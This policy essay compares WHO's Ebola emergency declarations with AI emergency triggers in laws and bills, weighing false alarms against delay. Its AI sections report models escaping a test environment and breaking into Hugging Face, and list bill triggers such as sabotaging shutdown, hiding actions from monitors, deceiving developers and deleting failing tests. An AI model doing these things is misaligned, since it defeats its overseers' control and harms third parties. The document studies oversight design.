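The cost-loss rule shows why a middle level of alert is attractive. Suppose a full declaration would cost a region £200 million in lost trade and travel, and would prevent £1 billion of harm if the outbreak proved serious. The declaration is worthwhile when the chance of a serious outbreak is above 20%. Suppose also that a milder alert, which sends experts and money without frightening traders, would cost £10 million and prevent £200 million of harm in a serious outbreak. The alert is worthwhile when the chance is above 5%. At a 10% chance, the WHO should issue the milder alert if it has that option,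 and otherwise make no declaration.

The middle-level alert also raises the threshold for the full declaration, from 20% to about 24%, because the alert already prevents some of the harm. That is sensible if WHO makes the full declaration when the evidence requires it. But if WHO were afraid of offending governments, it might stay at the middle level for months and say that it had acted. The benefit also depends on governments and airlines treating the alert as mild. If governments closed borders over it, the alert would do almost as much harm as a PHEIC and bring less help.

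In the 2024 amendments, governments rejected the proposed early action alert and added a level above the PHEIC, the pandemic emergency. *To tier or not to tier* describes this as a "ratchet effect", in which an organisation's exceptional power becomes a normal part of its rules. The opposite happened after H1N1, when a backlash led WHO to separate national action from its global influenza phases.

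The new level does not address the disputes of 2014, 2019 and January 2020, when WHO and its advisers argued over whether an outbreak was serious enough for a PHEIC. A higher category gives them no new option in such cases. It might help indirectly, because a PHEIC is now WHO's second-highest alert, as Health Policy Watch notes, and declaring one may feel less drastic. The 2026 Ebola outbreak is the first PHEIC since the amendments took effect, so there is too little evidence to tell.

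### Three months undetected

Bundibugyo virus is one of several species of Ebola virus. Before 2026 it had caused two known outbreaks, in Uganda in 2007 and the DRC in 2012, and killed roughly 30% to 50% of patients. The 2026 outbreak began in or near Mongbwalu, a mining town in Ituri province in the north-eastern DRC.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-February | The virus starts to circulate, according to later genetic evidence |
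| 9 March to 22 April | Four unexplained clusters or suspected cases appear in the DRC, Burundi and South Sudan |
| Mid-April | Congolese health officials begin to suspect Ebola |
| 24 April | The first known patient, a health worker, falls ill |
| 30 April | A laboratory in Bunia, Ituri's capital, tests the first samples and finds no Ebola |
| 5 May | WHO receives an alert about an unknown illness in Mongbwalu that killed four health workers within four days |
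| 13 May | A rapid response team investigates |
| 14–15 May | A laboratory in Kinshasa identifies Bundibugyo virus |
| 17 May | WHO declares a PHEIC |
| 19 May | The Emergency Committee meets and agrees |

Estimates of how long the virus had gone unnoticed grew. WHO (2026) at first described a "four-week detection gap" between the first known patient's symptoms and the laboratory result, although the dates it gave were 19 days apart. On 20 May, according to Reuters (2026), WHO said the outbreak had probably begun two months earlier. By August, genetic sequencing had moved the estimated start back to mid-February.

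Bhadelia, Gikandi and Lassmann (2026), who run a surveillance programme that collects reports from media and officials, describe the early clusters in *Regional signals preceding the 2026 Bundibugyo virus disease outbreak*. In each cluster, patients had symptoms that fitted a haemorrhagic fever, initial tests were negative or unresolved, and nobody announced a cause. The largest was in Burundi, where 35 people fell ill, five died, and tests for more than 200 pathogens found nothing.

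Bhadelia and colleagues do not claim that these patients had Bundibugyo virus. One cluster was in Kasaï, which is far from Ituri and often has undiagnosed illnesses. Declaring an emergency over every such cluster would raise many false alarms. But sending samples for broader testing is far less burdensome than a declaration, so it is worthwhile even when the virus is much less likely to be present.

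Officials in Ituri sent samples for testing, but the test could not detect Bundibugyo, the Ebola species behind the outbreak. GeneXpert, the machine that most Congolese laboratories relied on for Ebola, could detect only the Zaire species, which had caused most earlier outbreaks. MSF Access' *The diagnostic blind spot in the 2026 Bundibugyo Ebola disease outbreak* (2026) explains that laboratories can run only the manufacturer's own test kits on the machine, and the manufacturer had no kit for Bundibugyo. Much of this equipment dates from the response to the 2014 outbreak, which was also caused by the Zaire species.

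More samples tested negative in May. Officials eventually sent some to the national laboratory in Kinshasa, hundreds of miles away, which found the virus. The laboratory's director, Jean-Jacques Muyembe, who had sent teams into communities during the DRC's 2014 outbreak, described these events to reporters for Michigan Public's *Ebola testing has improved in DRC but still isn't nearly enough* (2026).

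An invented example shows how little those negative results meant. Suppose officials in Bunia had started with a 30% chance that the cause was the Zaire species, 3% that it was another Ebola species, and 67% that it was something else. Twenty negative results would almost rule out the Zaire species and raise the other two chances in proportion, so the chance of another Ebola species would rise to 4.3%. If the deaths of four health workers in four days were ten times as likely with an Ebola virus as with the remaining causes, that chance would then rise to about 31%. Someone who treated the negative results as evidence against every kind of Ebola would have lowered their estimate for the other Ebola species when they should have raised it.

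### Two days or twelve

WHO declared the emergency two days after the laboratory result and 12 days after the alert of 5 May. The longer figure is the right measure of delay if the alert alone was enough to act on, which is debatable. The illness had not yet been identified and WHO knew of no cases abroad, but health workers were dying in a mining town that many people travelled through.

WHO waited for laboratory results before announcing the outbreak, and Think Global Health (2026) reports that some critics thought it too slow to share what it knew. Meanwhile the virus reached Uganda, where a man who had travelled from the DRC entered a hospital in Kampala on 11 May and died three days later. If governments had adopted an early action alert, it would have suited these ten days better than a PHEIC.

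The evidence was unusually strong after the laboratory result. Eight of the first 13 samples in Kinshasa were positive, which suggested that many more people were infected. Uganda confirmed two cases within 24 hours in travellers with no apparent link to each other. Two unconnected patients are unlikely to reach the same foreign city in the same week unless the outbreak at home is already large.

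Tedros declared the PHEIC after consulting the health ministers of both countries. "I did not do this lightly", he told the World Health Assembly, according to EMJ's *Emergency Committee Convene on Ebola*. The declaration gives evidence for each of the three criteria separately, as Mullen and colleagues had recommended six years earlier.

Tedros saved two days by declaring the emergency before the committee met on 19 May, when it agreed with him. More importantly, declaring first meant that a divided committee could not delay the decision, as one had over COVID-19. He had less reason to fear the governments' reaction than Chan had in 2014. Guinea had withheld information on suspected cases, whereas WHO thanked the DRC and Uganda for their "frankness" about the risk.

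This makes it hard to tell whether WHO had become more willing to declare emergencies. A Director-General with the same threshold as in 2014 might also have declared one quickly, given better evidence and two cooperative governments.

The fast declaration did not prevent the side effects that officials had feared in 2014. WHO advised every country to keep its borders open, but many governments responded with disproportionate measures that lacked scientific support, according to Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law.

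### Why the outbreak grew anyway

The DRC had 51 confirmed cases on 20 May and 896 by 17 June. Some of the early increase came from laboratories working through a backlog. Six months after the declaration, on 17 November, the country had 11,613 confirmed cases and 5,678 deaths, according to WHO (2026). WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) reports 12,550 cases and 6,209 deaths by 2 December. Between early September and early December, the count grew by about 67 cases a day. It was no longer doubling every few weeks, but the daily number of new cases was not falling much. The true number of infections is higher. In August the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention (Africa CDC) estimated that the outbreak might be three times as large as the confirmed figures.

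Late detection probably did more damage than anything in the decision to declare an emergency. The West African outbreak had fewer than 100 suspected cases when WHO announced it in March 2014, while the 2026 outbreak had 246 when the DRC announced it. If cases doubled every 16 to 30 days, as they did in West Africa in mid-2014, a test that worked on 30 April would have let the response start with 29% to 48% fewer cases. By the same calculation, declaring the emergency two days sooner, without waiting for the committee, reduced the number by only 5% to 8%.

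Conflict made the response much harder. Fighting, which had newly displaced more than 100,000 people in Ituri, kept surveillance teams out of some areas and delayed the transport of samples. By 15 May health workers had listed 65 people who had been in contact with patients, and several of those people fell ill and died before anyone could isolate them. In October and November, teams followed up 79% to 84% of contacts, below the 95% target. Of the 720 deaths reported in the three weeks to 17 November, 452 occurred outside treatment centres, where patients are more likely to infect their families. WHO calls rising insecurity the greatest obstacle to expanding the response.

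The lack of a vaccine also mattered, but it can't by itself explain the outbreak's size. The 2012 Bundibugyo outbreak in the DRC ended after 59 confirmed and probable cases, without a vaccine. The 2018–2020 Ebola outbreak is a rough comparison. It struck the same two provinces during a conflict, but involved the Zaire species, for which a vaccine existed. It lasted about two years but remained much smaller than the 2026 outbreak. That fits the view that a vaccine would have helped, although the outbreaks also differed in how far the virus had spread before anyone noticed.

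Vaccine work moved quickly once the virus was identified. The University of Oxford began testing a vaccine in people on 13 July, and Moderna followed on 3 August. On 20 August WHO announced 70,000 doses of the existing Zaire vaccine for health workers and for a trial, hoping it would give some protection. By then the DRC had more than 5,000 confirmed cases.

The evidence that aid cuts delayed detection is weaker. Think Global Health reports that many critics blamed poor surveillance on the closure of the US Agency for International Development and staff cuts at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). These cuts may have left fewer people to investigate the early deaths or send samples to Kinshasa. But the machines in Bunia would have missed Bundibugyo virus even with full funding, and nobody has measured how much sooner a better-funded system would have found it.

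Slow payment during the response is easier to document. By 23 August donors had pledged $1.3 billion, two and a half times the $518 million that WHO and Africa CDC had budgeted up to the end of November. Donors had paid out $333 million, according to The Independent Panel's *We Are Losing the Fight Against the Bundibugyo Ebola Outbreak* (2026). Research and access to medical products had received more than budgeted, while work with communities had received about half its budget. Health workers reported going unpaid. The official tracker leaves out more than $512 million that the United States has announced, and it is unclear how much of that is new money or available for the response in the DRC.

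### Uganda, and what speed can buy

The declaration also covered Uganda, where the virus spread very differently. Uganda had 19 confirmed cases and two deaths by 17 June and found no new cases after 16 July. In WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026), the committee praised Uganda's rapid control of the virus and called its growth in the DRC a matter of "grave concern".

Uganda identified the virus four days after its first known patient entered hospital, because its laboratory in Kampala had a test that could detect it. It then quarantined contacts, screened travellers at the border and postponed the annual Martyrs' Day celebrations, which attract up to two million people. Uganda had no Bundibugyo vaccine either. Kenya and Nigeria later had cases too, and by mid-November both were partway through the 42 days without new cases needed to declare their outbreaks over.

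The comparison suggests that early identification and access to patients matter more than the declaration, since the same declaration covered both countries from the same day. But the comparison is imperfect, because Uganda began with a few imported cases while the DRC began with hundreds of suspected ones, and Uganda did not have to trace contacts in a war zone. Uganda had also confirmed its first case before WHO declared the PHEIC, so it would probably have acted anyway.

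The West African outbreak of 2014 is a better comparison for the speed of the decision, because the detection delays were almost the same.

| | West Africa, 2014 | DRC and Uganda, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First infection to announcement | 87 days | About 90 days |
| Announcement to PHEIC | 138 days | 2 days |
| Known size when WHO declared | About 1,700 cases | 10 confirmed and 246 suspected cases |
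| Recorded toll | About 28,600 cases and 11,325 deaths | 12,550 confirmed cases and 6,209 deaths in the DRC by 2 December |

WHO declared the 2026 emergency with almost no decision delay, and a very large outbreak still followed, so a fast declaration is not enough to contain Ebola. The speed may still have helped, but nobody can know what would have happened if WHO had waited until October, as it would have with a delay like that of 2014. In June the CDC projected that the outbreak could reach 20,000 cases by August, but the confirmed count on 22 August was just over 5,500. The response may have prevented some of the projected cases, but undercounting or an overly pessimistic projection could also explain the gap.

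This case also cannot show how governments would treat a fast declaration that proved wrong. The emergency was real, so Tedros never had to defend raising a false alarm without his committee.

The Independent Panel thinks faster declarations would not solve the main problem. "Once a public health emergency is declared, it means we're already acting too late", Clark said in October 2026. She and Torreele called for investment in primary care and in communities that can report outbreaks themselves. Ebola spread undetected in Ituri for three months, which supports their argument. Torreele accepts that WHO should still declare an emergency when an outbreak is out of control, but calls it wasteful and expensive to act so late.

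However, late action can still prevent most of the harm. WHO knew of about 80 suspected deaths in Ituri when it declared the PHEIC, so nearly all the recorded deaths came afterwards, when governments had been warned and had promised money. By the hundredth day, donors had paid $753,200 of the $66.5 million needed for patient care, according to the official tracker.

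## The AI triggers in current laws and bills, and the errors they would make

The rules for declaring an AI emergency are much newer than WHO's, and some of the most important are still bills. They apply mainly to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. Some triggers lead to a report or an investigation, while others let an official restrict or shut down a model.

The European Union's AI Act lets a scientific panel raise an alert about a model. California's SB 53 has required developers to report serious incidents since January 2026, and New York's similar RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

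Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the U.S. House on 23 July. It was still in committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran unveiled another House bill, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), the same day. The AI company Anthropic has also circulated a draft bill among lawmakers, and Politico published it in October. Anthropic then promised to rewrite part of it, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

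| Trigger | Who certifies | What the certifier must find | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 90 | EU scientific panel | "Reason to suspect" a concrete risk | The European Commission may investigate |
| SB 53 | The developer | A critical safety incident, usually one that has done harm | Report to the state within 15 days |
| RAISE Act | The developer | A safety incident | Report to the state within 72 hours |
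| FRONTIER Act, reports | The developer | Reasonable belief that a critical safety incident has occurred | Report to the Commerce Department within 72 hours |
| FRONTIER Act, orders | The Secretary of Commerce | An imminent catastrophic risk | Suspension or restriction of a model, at first for up to 45 days |
| AI Kill Switch Act | The Secretary of Homeland Security | A covered incident "has occurred" | Any proportionate step, up to shutdown |
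| Anthropic's draft | A federal court, at the Commerce Department's request | A foreseeable and imminent risk of great harm | A block on releasing or using a model |

A mistaken report or investigation does little harm, so under the cost-loss rule the first four triggers can have low thresholds. A mistaken order could take away a product that millions of people use, which justifies a higher threshold for the last three.

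### Alerts and reports

The mildest trigger is in *Article 90* of the EU's AI Act. The scientific panel, which the European Commission appointed in June 2026, may send a "qualified alert" to the EU's AI Office if it suspects that a model either poses a concrete, identifiable risk across the Union or meets the Act's conditions for "systemic risk", which bring extra duties. The panel must give its reasons and describe the facts. The Commission may then investigate, but it has no duty to do so and no deadline for deciding.

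A false alert would take up some of the AI Office's time and create some paperwork for the developer. The greater danger is that the panel raises a justified alert and nobody acts on it. The qualified alert resembles the "early action alert" that governments refused to give WHO, except that it goes to one body that can demand information from the developer.

Under the American reporting rules, the developer certifies that an incident has happened. SB 53 covers four kinds of critical safety incident: unauthorised access to a model's weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control of a model, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) found that only the deception trigger works without confirmed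 harm.

The FRONTIER Act uses almost the same list but drops the harm requirement for stolen weights and loss of control. The 72 hours start when the developer has facts that support a "reasonable belief" in an incident, so it can't wait to finish an internal investigation before reporting. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell law enforcement within 24 hours.

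A low reporting threshold would produce many reports of harmless events. Suppose developers file 500 reports a year and two describe a real danger. The false alarm ratio is 99.6%, which is acceptable if officials can pick out the two within a day, but not if those two wait three months for review. The bill requires a new Under Secretary of Commerce to review every developer's report but sets no deadline. The same official would also write the rules and license outside evaluators. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* argues that the bill does little to set up the office that would do this work.

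The bill would also replace some existing state protections. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of the laws the bill is meant to override. State attorneys general could opt in to receive the federal reports and could sue developers that broke the reporting rules, but states could no longer impose reporting rules of their own.

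### Orders to restrict a model

The FRONTIER Act defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model evading control, committing an attack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or helping to make a weapon. The risk is imminent if it is "present or impending". The thresholds apply to predicted harm, so the Secretary could act before anyone was hurt. Like WHO's definition of an emergency, the Act does not specify how likely the harm must be.

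The cost-loss rule shows how much that omission matters. Suppose suspending a popular model costs its developer and users $20 million a day, or $900 million over 45 days. If the order would prevent $1 billion of damage, about the smallest loss that counts, it is worthwhile only if the chance of that damage exceeds 90%. If it would prevent $100 billion of damage, the threshold is 0.9%. Restricting one dangerous feature might cost only $1 million a day, which lowers the threshold for the $1 billion loss to 4.5%. The bill allows such partial restrictions, so the Secretary could often act on weaker evidence by ordering one instead of a suspension.

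The first order is provisional and needs only a preliminary determination, without the written finding or technical assessment that a final order may require. The Secretary must normally give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, but can skip both if the danger is too imminent.

The developer then has ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary has 30 days from the request to hold it and decide. The Secretary can issue a final order, which lasts 90 days and is renewable, only after that decision and while the provisional order is still in force. If both sides use all their time, the Secretary has five days left to issue the final order. After that the provisional order lapses, and the Secretary cannot issue another on the same facts. This prevents an endless series of provisional orders, but a missed deadline could leave a model that is still dangerous with no order in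 force.

Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to hire a licensed evaluator. An evaluator that finds an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours. An evaluator could lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to lack adequate safeguards, unless it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix. The bill has no comparable penalty for a false alarm. This imbalance gives evaluators a reason to warn too readily, though they may hesitate to upset the developers that pay them.

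The Secretary has no deadline for deciding whether to issue an order after a referral, and the AI Kill Switch Act sets none for its certifier. Deadlines for reports can shorten detection delay, but in the summer of 2014 WHO already had strong evidence about Ebola and still waited to declare an emergency.

The AI Kill Switch Act is harder to classify. It covers any of four events outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", meaning deliberate tests of a model's weaknesses:

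- a model sabotages a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- a model's unintended conduct kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
- a model hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

Three of these require no harm, and the last is extremely broad. A coding agent that deletes a failing test instead of fixing the program could count as pursuing an unintended goal, so if officials read the definition literally, covered incidents could happen every day. The threshold would then depend on what the Secretary considered "proportionate", which companies could not predict from the text. The bill could therefore produce severe false alarms, although the Secretary could respond to a minor event with a minor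 restriction.

The bill can also delay orders, because the Secretary must determine that an incident has already happened. Even a convincing expert forecast of disaster would not be enough. A developer could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours or go to court, but asking for reconsideration would not suspend the order, and the order would not expire automatically.

Anthropic's draft is the least likely to produce a false alarm. Its harm thresholds match those in the FRONTIER Act, but the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court before blocking a model. The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to outside evaluators, according to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*. The court would also have to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, users and the public.

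Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objects that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model alone. In terms of the cost-loss rule, the draft explicitly tells the court to count *C* but does not tell it to count *L*. A judge would probably consider *L* anyway, since the department has to show a risk of great harm, but the wording favours inaction. Outside evaluators would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours, as under the FRONTIER Act, but they would need no licence, so they would have less to lose by missing a danger. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expects them to compete by offering the least demanding checks.

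Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) describes how the White House abruptly restricted new models from OpenAI and Anthropic in the summer of 2026 over possible security risks. A company that distrusts the government may reasonably want a judge to test the government's evidence first. Under the FRONTIER Act, courts could hear constitutional claims but could not otherwise review a provisional order until a final order followed.

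But a mistaken provisional order lasts at most 45 days, while the damage from a catastrophe during the court case may be permanent. Courts can act within days in an emergency, though only after the department has prepared its case.

Both texts would also allow only one route for deciding whether to restrict a model. The FRONTIER Act would bar every other federal official, including the president, from restricting a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. Anthropic's draft goes further and would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model on catastrophic-risk grounds. This would protect developers from conflicting orders, but if the Commerce Department missed a danger, other officials could not step in on the same grounds.

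Anthropic itself says in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that governments should have legal authority to block dangerous deployments. Anthony Cimino, its head of federal affairs, said Anthropic's draft bill did not include everything the company wanted (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). Hashim, who is otherwise very critical, thinks the draft handles containment failures and automated AI research better than the FRONTIER Act does.

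### Why triggers that require harm are late

Suppose thieves copy a model's weights on 1 March, the developer notices on 4 March, and the thieves use the model in an attack that kills several people on 1 July. Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer would have to report the theft by 7 March. Under SB 53, the theft becomes reportable only once it has hurt someone, so the developer would have nothing to report until 1 July, 119 days after it noticed the theft. The developer may never report it, because it may not learn that the attackers used its model.

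Gomez and colleagues describe this as a gap between what different people can see, since the developer sees only the theft and the police see only the later harm. They argue for acting before harm occurs when severe, irreversible harm is likely, there is little time to intervene, and nobody can see both the danger and its result. The duty to notify WHO of any smallpox case works the same way.

When harm builds up gradually, a higher threshold means a longer delay. If a failure has killed one person and the total doubles every week, a ten-death trigger is met after about three weeks and a 50-death trigger after about five and a half. If the harm comes all at once, both triggers are met only after the disaster, too late to warn anyone.

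The EU's rules on serious incidents have the same weakness. Gomez and colleagues found that all four types of incident defined in the rules require harm to have occurred, with a partial exception for violations of fundamental rights. The Commission's guidelines and a code of practice also cover cybersecurity breaches, but neither is binding, as LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains.

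An advantage of triggers based on harm is that deaths and damage are hard to dismiss as speculation. A certifier who waits for them will raise few false alarms and face less criticism for overreacting. An order can also prevent further harm if the model is still in use. But if the harm comes from a single large attack, waiting for that evidence means acting too late to prevent it.

### A stress test on ten incidents

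Gomez and colleagues wanted to know whether escalation rules catch the incidents they are meant to catch. They designed eight criteria, drawing on AI law and on rules from health, finance, aviation and other fields, and applied them to ten documented incidents. They also varied the facts of each incident to see when the result would change.

An assessor first asks whether AI helped cause the incident and whether the incident is within the law's scope. The assessor then immediately escalates any incident that involves loss of control, theft of model weights or help with a weapon of mass destruction. For other incidents, the assessor checks for earlier incidents with the same root cause, rates the type and severity of the harm, and considers whether the harm can spread across borders or become irreversible. The last criterion covers near misses. "Escalate" means that the incident needs international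 coordination, "alert" means that others should receive information or support, and "discard" means that no international response is needed.

| Incident | Result |
|---|---|
| State-sponsored cyber-espionage with AI help | Escalate |
| Mass production of sexualised images without consent | Escalate |
| Psychological harm to chatbot users | Escalate |
| Russian influence campaigns | Escalate |
| Disinformation planted in AI training data | Escalate |
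| Exposed database on a platform for AI agents | Alert |
| AI agent's public attack on a software maintainer | Alert |
| Alleged ricin plot, with no confirmed AI role | Discard |
| Military targeting systems | Discard |
| Company's alleged failure to report a violent user | Discard |

These results apply only to the new criteria and don't show that existing laws would have caught five of the ten incidents. Nobody independently decided which incidents deserved escalation, so the test cannot give a hit rate or a false alarm rate. The two Russian disinformation cases also overlap, since they share an entry in the AI Incident Database.

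Two of the five escalations depended heavily on judgement. Escalation on severity requires level 4 or 5. On the written scale, neither the sexualised images nor the psychological harm reached level 4 in any category, although both reached level 3 in several. Gomez and colleagues escalated them by assessing many small harms together. An assessor who applied the scale strictly would have escalated only three of the ten.

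The test is more useful for explaining why rules miss incidents. Besides the requirement of confirmed harm, Gomez and colleagues identify three other causes of under-detection:

**Triggers that assess each incident alone can miss severe harm that builds up across many incidents.** At the peak, users of the chatbot Grok made about 6,700 sexualised images an hour without the subjects' consent. Millions of such images are a severe harm, even if each one may be a moderate harm. SB 53 counts harm from "a single incident". The FRONTIER Act, a newer bill, would not fix this because its definition of catastrophic risk does the same. EU financial rules, by contrast, require firms to combine technical failures that have the same root cause.

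**Some thresholds are hard to apply.** A developer cannot easily tell from its own data whether a model has infringed a fundamental right. Precise numbers avoid that problem but leave gaps. A breach that causes documented psychological harm among 10,000 users can fall below both a threshold of 50 serious injuries and one of $1 billion in damage. The EU's financial rules use several lower thresholds, such as whether a failure affects 100,000 clients or lasts more than 24 hours.

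**Looking for an event when the harm is continuous.** OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of a mental health emergency such as psychosis or mania. Gomez and colleagues put this at around 500,000 people. The harm has no start date, so a rule based on events would either never trigger or stay triggered permanently. Gomez and colleagues suggest escalating when the rate rises unusually far above its normal level, as in detecting an outbreak from sewage readings. But that requires an agreed definition of the harm and a reliable baseline, and AI companies don't yet share either.

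Gomez and colleagues assessed the law as it stood in April 2026, before the federal bills appeared. They acknowledge that ten incidents cannot represent every risk and that other assessors might reach different results.

### Developers that certify their own thresholds

AI companies had their own triggers before these laws. Anthropic's safety policy set a threshold for models that could substantially help someone with basic technical training to make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. A model that crossed it needed a set of protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which included filters against dangerous questions and stronger security for the model's weights.

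Anthropic activated ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 without having determined whether the model had crossed the threshold. It said it could no longer rule this out, as it had for earlier models. OpenAI similarly treated ChatGPT agent as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry in July 2025, and GPT-5.3-Codex as having "High" capability in cybersecurity in February 2026. In both cases, OpenAI acknowledged that it lacked definitive evidence that the model could do the severe harm in question.

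In these decisions, the companies applied protections because they could not show that a model was safe enough without them. This avoids a long wait for proof of danger, and it makes sense when the protections have only small downsides. Filters may block some legitimate questions and security costs money, but the companies could still release their models. If protections would cost $10 million and prevent $1 billion of harm, they would be worthwhile whenever the probability of that harm was above 1%.

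These precautionary activations are therefore weak evidence that a company would act as readily if crossing a threshold meant withdrawing its best product. Withdrawal would cost far more, and the company would bear most of that cost while the public received most of the benefit. Competitors might also keep selling similar models.

If nobody uses the model to make a weapon after an alarm, it is hard to tell whether the alarm was false or the response worked, as when an outbreak fades after a declaration. A company can gain from either error, since missing a threshold saves it money and wrongly reporting that its model has crossed one advertises how powerful the model is. Outsiders need the test results to judge whether the company was right.

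The FRONTIER Act would allow some outside checking. Large developers would have to publish their thresholds, explain any significant change within 30 days, and pay for an annual audit of whether they had followed their own rules. Developers would still decide whether a model had crossed a threshold, but they would find it harder to change one without outsiders noticing.

### The July 2026 incidents as a test of reporting

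On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had left an isolated test environment during an internal evaluation of their cyber abilities and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face had reported the break-in publicly five days earlier. OpenAI later acknowledged other incidents, including one involving an Australian government health portal, according to LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China*.

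The victim therefore told the public about the break-in before the developer did. This shows the value of evidence from outside the developer, since a victim can notice an attack that the developer has missed or not yet disclosed. The order of the announcements doesn't show when either company first knew of the break-in, or whether they had been in contact beforehand.

The sponsors of the AI Kill Switch Act cited the incident in support of their bill. But Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* points out that the bill excludes structured testing, so the same event would apparently not trigger an order. The mismatch may have arisen because the published text is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI's disclosure. A lawyer could argue that the exclusion no longer applied once the models had left the test environment, because the bill defines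 red-teaming as testing in "a controlled environment". However, the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", so it's unclear whether that argument would succeed.

OpenAI would probably have had to report the incident under the FRONTIER Act. Loss of control counts under that bill even if it causes no injury or damage, and only the deception trigger has an exception for tests. OpenAI would have had to report within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had lost control of the models. The bill does not define loss of control, so a developer might still argue that a model that had left its test environment was under control if staff could switch it off.

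Under SB 53, OpenAI would probably have to report a break-in that injured nobody only if the models had deceived it to get around its controls. A developer could therefore have no clear duty to tell California that it had lost control of a model and that the model had entered another company's systems.

Even a prompt report under the FRONTIER Act would go confidentially to the Commerce Department, and the bill doesn't require the developer or the department to warn the victim. Hugging Face would still have had to discover the intrusion itself or rely on someone choosing to tell it.

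## How a certifier of AI triggers could trade speed against credibility

Whoever certifies AI emergencies will have less evidence to work from than a tornado forecaster or the WHO, because the first serious AI emergency would have no close precedent and experts disagree widely about how likely one is. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, cite a 2023 survey of people at top AI conferences in which 38% saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction if AI comes to outperform people at every task. A sceptical reply to such warnings in UnHerd (2026) points out that humanity has already survived plagues, nuclear bombs and ice ages. The certifier needs to know the chance that a particular model will do serious harm in the next few weeks, and neither source provides that estimate.

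The certifier may also lack agreed measures. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, points out that there is no accepted way to measure loss of control, or how far AI is speeding up its own development. Developers hold most of the evidence that does exist. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, found that detection depends on developers' own tests and monitoring, with little outside checking, and that a model may behave differently in a test than in use. WHO had a similar problem in 2014, when Guinea withheld figures on suspected Ebola cases, but MSF's doctors in the area could see for themselves that something was wrong.

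A declaration would benefit some people and harm others. A developer loses money when an official halts its model, and its rivals may gain its customers. Chatham House (2026) argues that rapid progress towards global AI rules may only become possible once the consequences of inaction are too serious to ignore, perhaps after a crisis. Campaigners for such rules who share that view have a reason to call an ambiguous event a crisis.

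Experts also disagree about how fast an emergency would develop. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) warns that some failures could outpace human decisions, for example when many AI agents react to one another. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) says people are more likely to lose control gradually. A sudden failure can be stopped only if someone decides almost instantly, and noticing a gradual one takes years of consistent records.

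### A short halt and a long one

Suppose a popular model may be about to help criminals carry out a huge cyberattack. The attack would do $10 billion of damage, or 100 units of $100 million each. Halting the model costs $20 million a day, so a ten-day halt costs 2 units and a 100-day halt costs 20. Suppose also that a false alarm would do 5 units of harm in later emergencies, because people would trust the certifier less, and that a missed emergency would do 50. In the earlier notation, *L* is 100, *K* is 5 and *M* is 50, so a halt that prevents the attack is worth ordering when

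*p* > (*C* + 5) / 155.

The threshold is about 4.5% for the short halt and 16% for the long one. A certifier who ignored credibility would use 2% and 20%. One who considered only credibility would use 9% for both, so taking credibility into account raises the threshold for the short halt and lowers it for the long one.

Nobody has measured *K* or *M* for AI, so the table shows how the thresholds change with other guesses at their values. The first figure in each cell is for the short halt and the second is for the long one.

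| | *M* = 0 | *M* = 50 | *M* = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ***K* = 1** | 3% / 21% | 2% / 14% | 1% / 7% |
| ***K* = 5** | 7% / 24% | 4.5% / 16% | 2% / 8% |
| ***K* = 20** | 18% / 33% | 13% / 24% | 7% / 12.5% |

The threshold for the short halt varies 18-fold, because when a halt costs little, the guess about *K* can matter more than the cost of the halt. The threshold for the long halt varies about fivefold. So the formula can't give the certifier a precise rule, but it does settle some cases. Under every guess in the table, a 20% chance of the attack justifies the short halt and a 0.5% chance does not.

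The example assumes that ten days are enough to prevent the whole loss. More realistically, testers might use the short halt to find out whether the danger is real, and the certifier would order the long halt only if it was. The short halt is then worth starting if the probability of danger is above about 5.2%. It is also better than ordering the long halt at once, unless the certifier is more than 90% sure of the danger. This advantage disappears if ten days of testing would reveal nothing.

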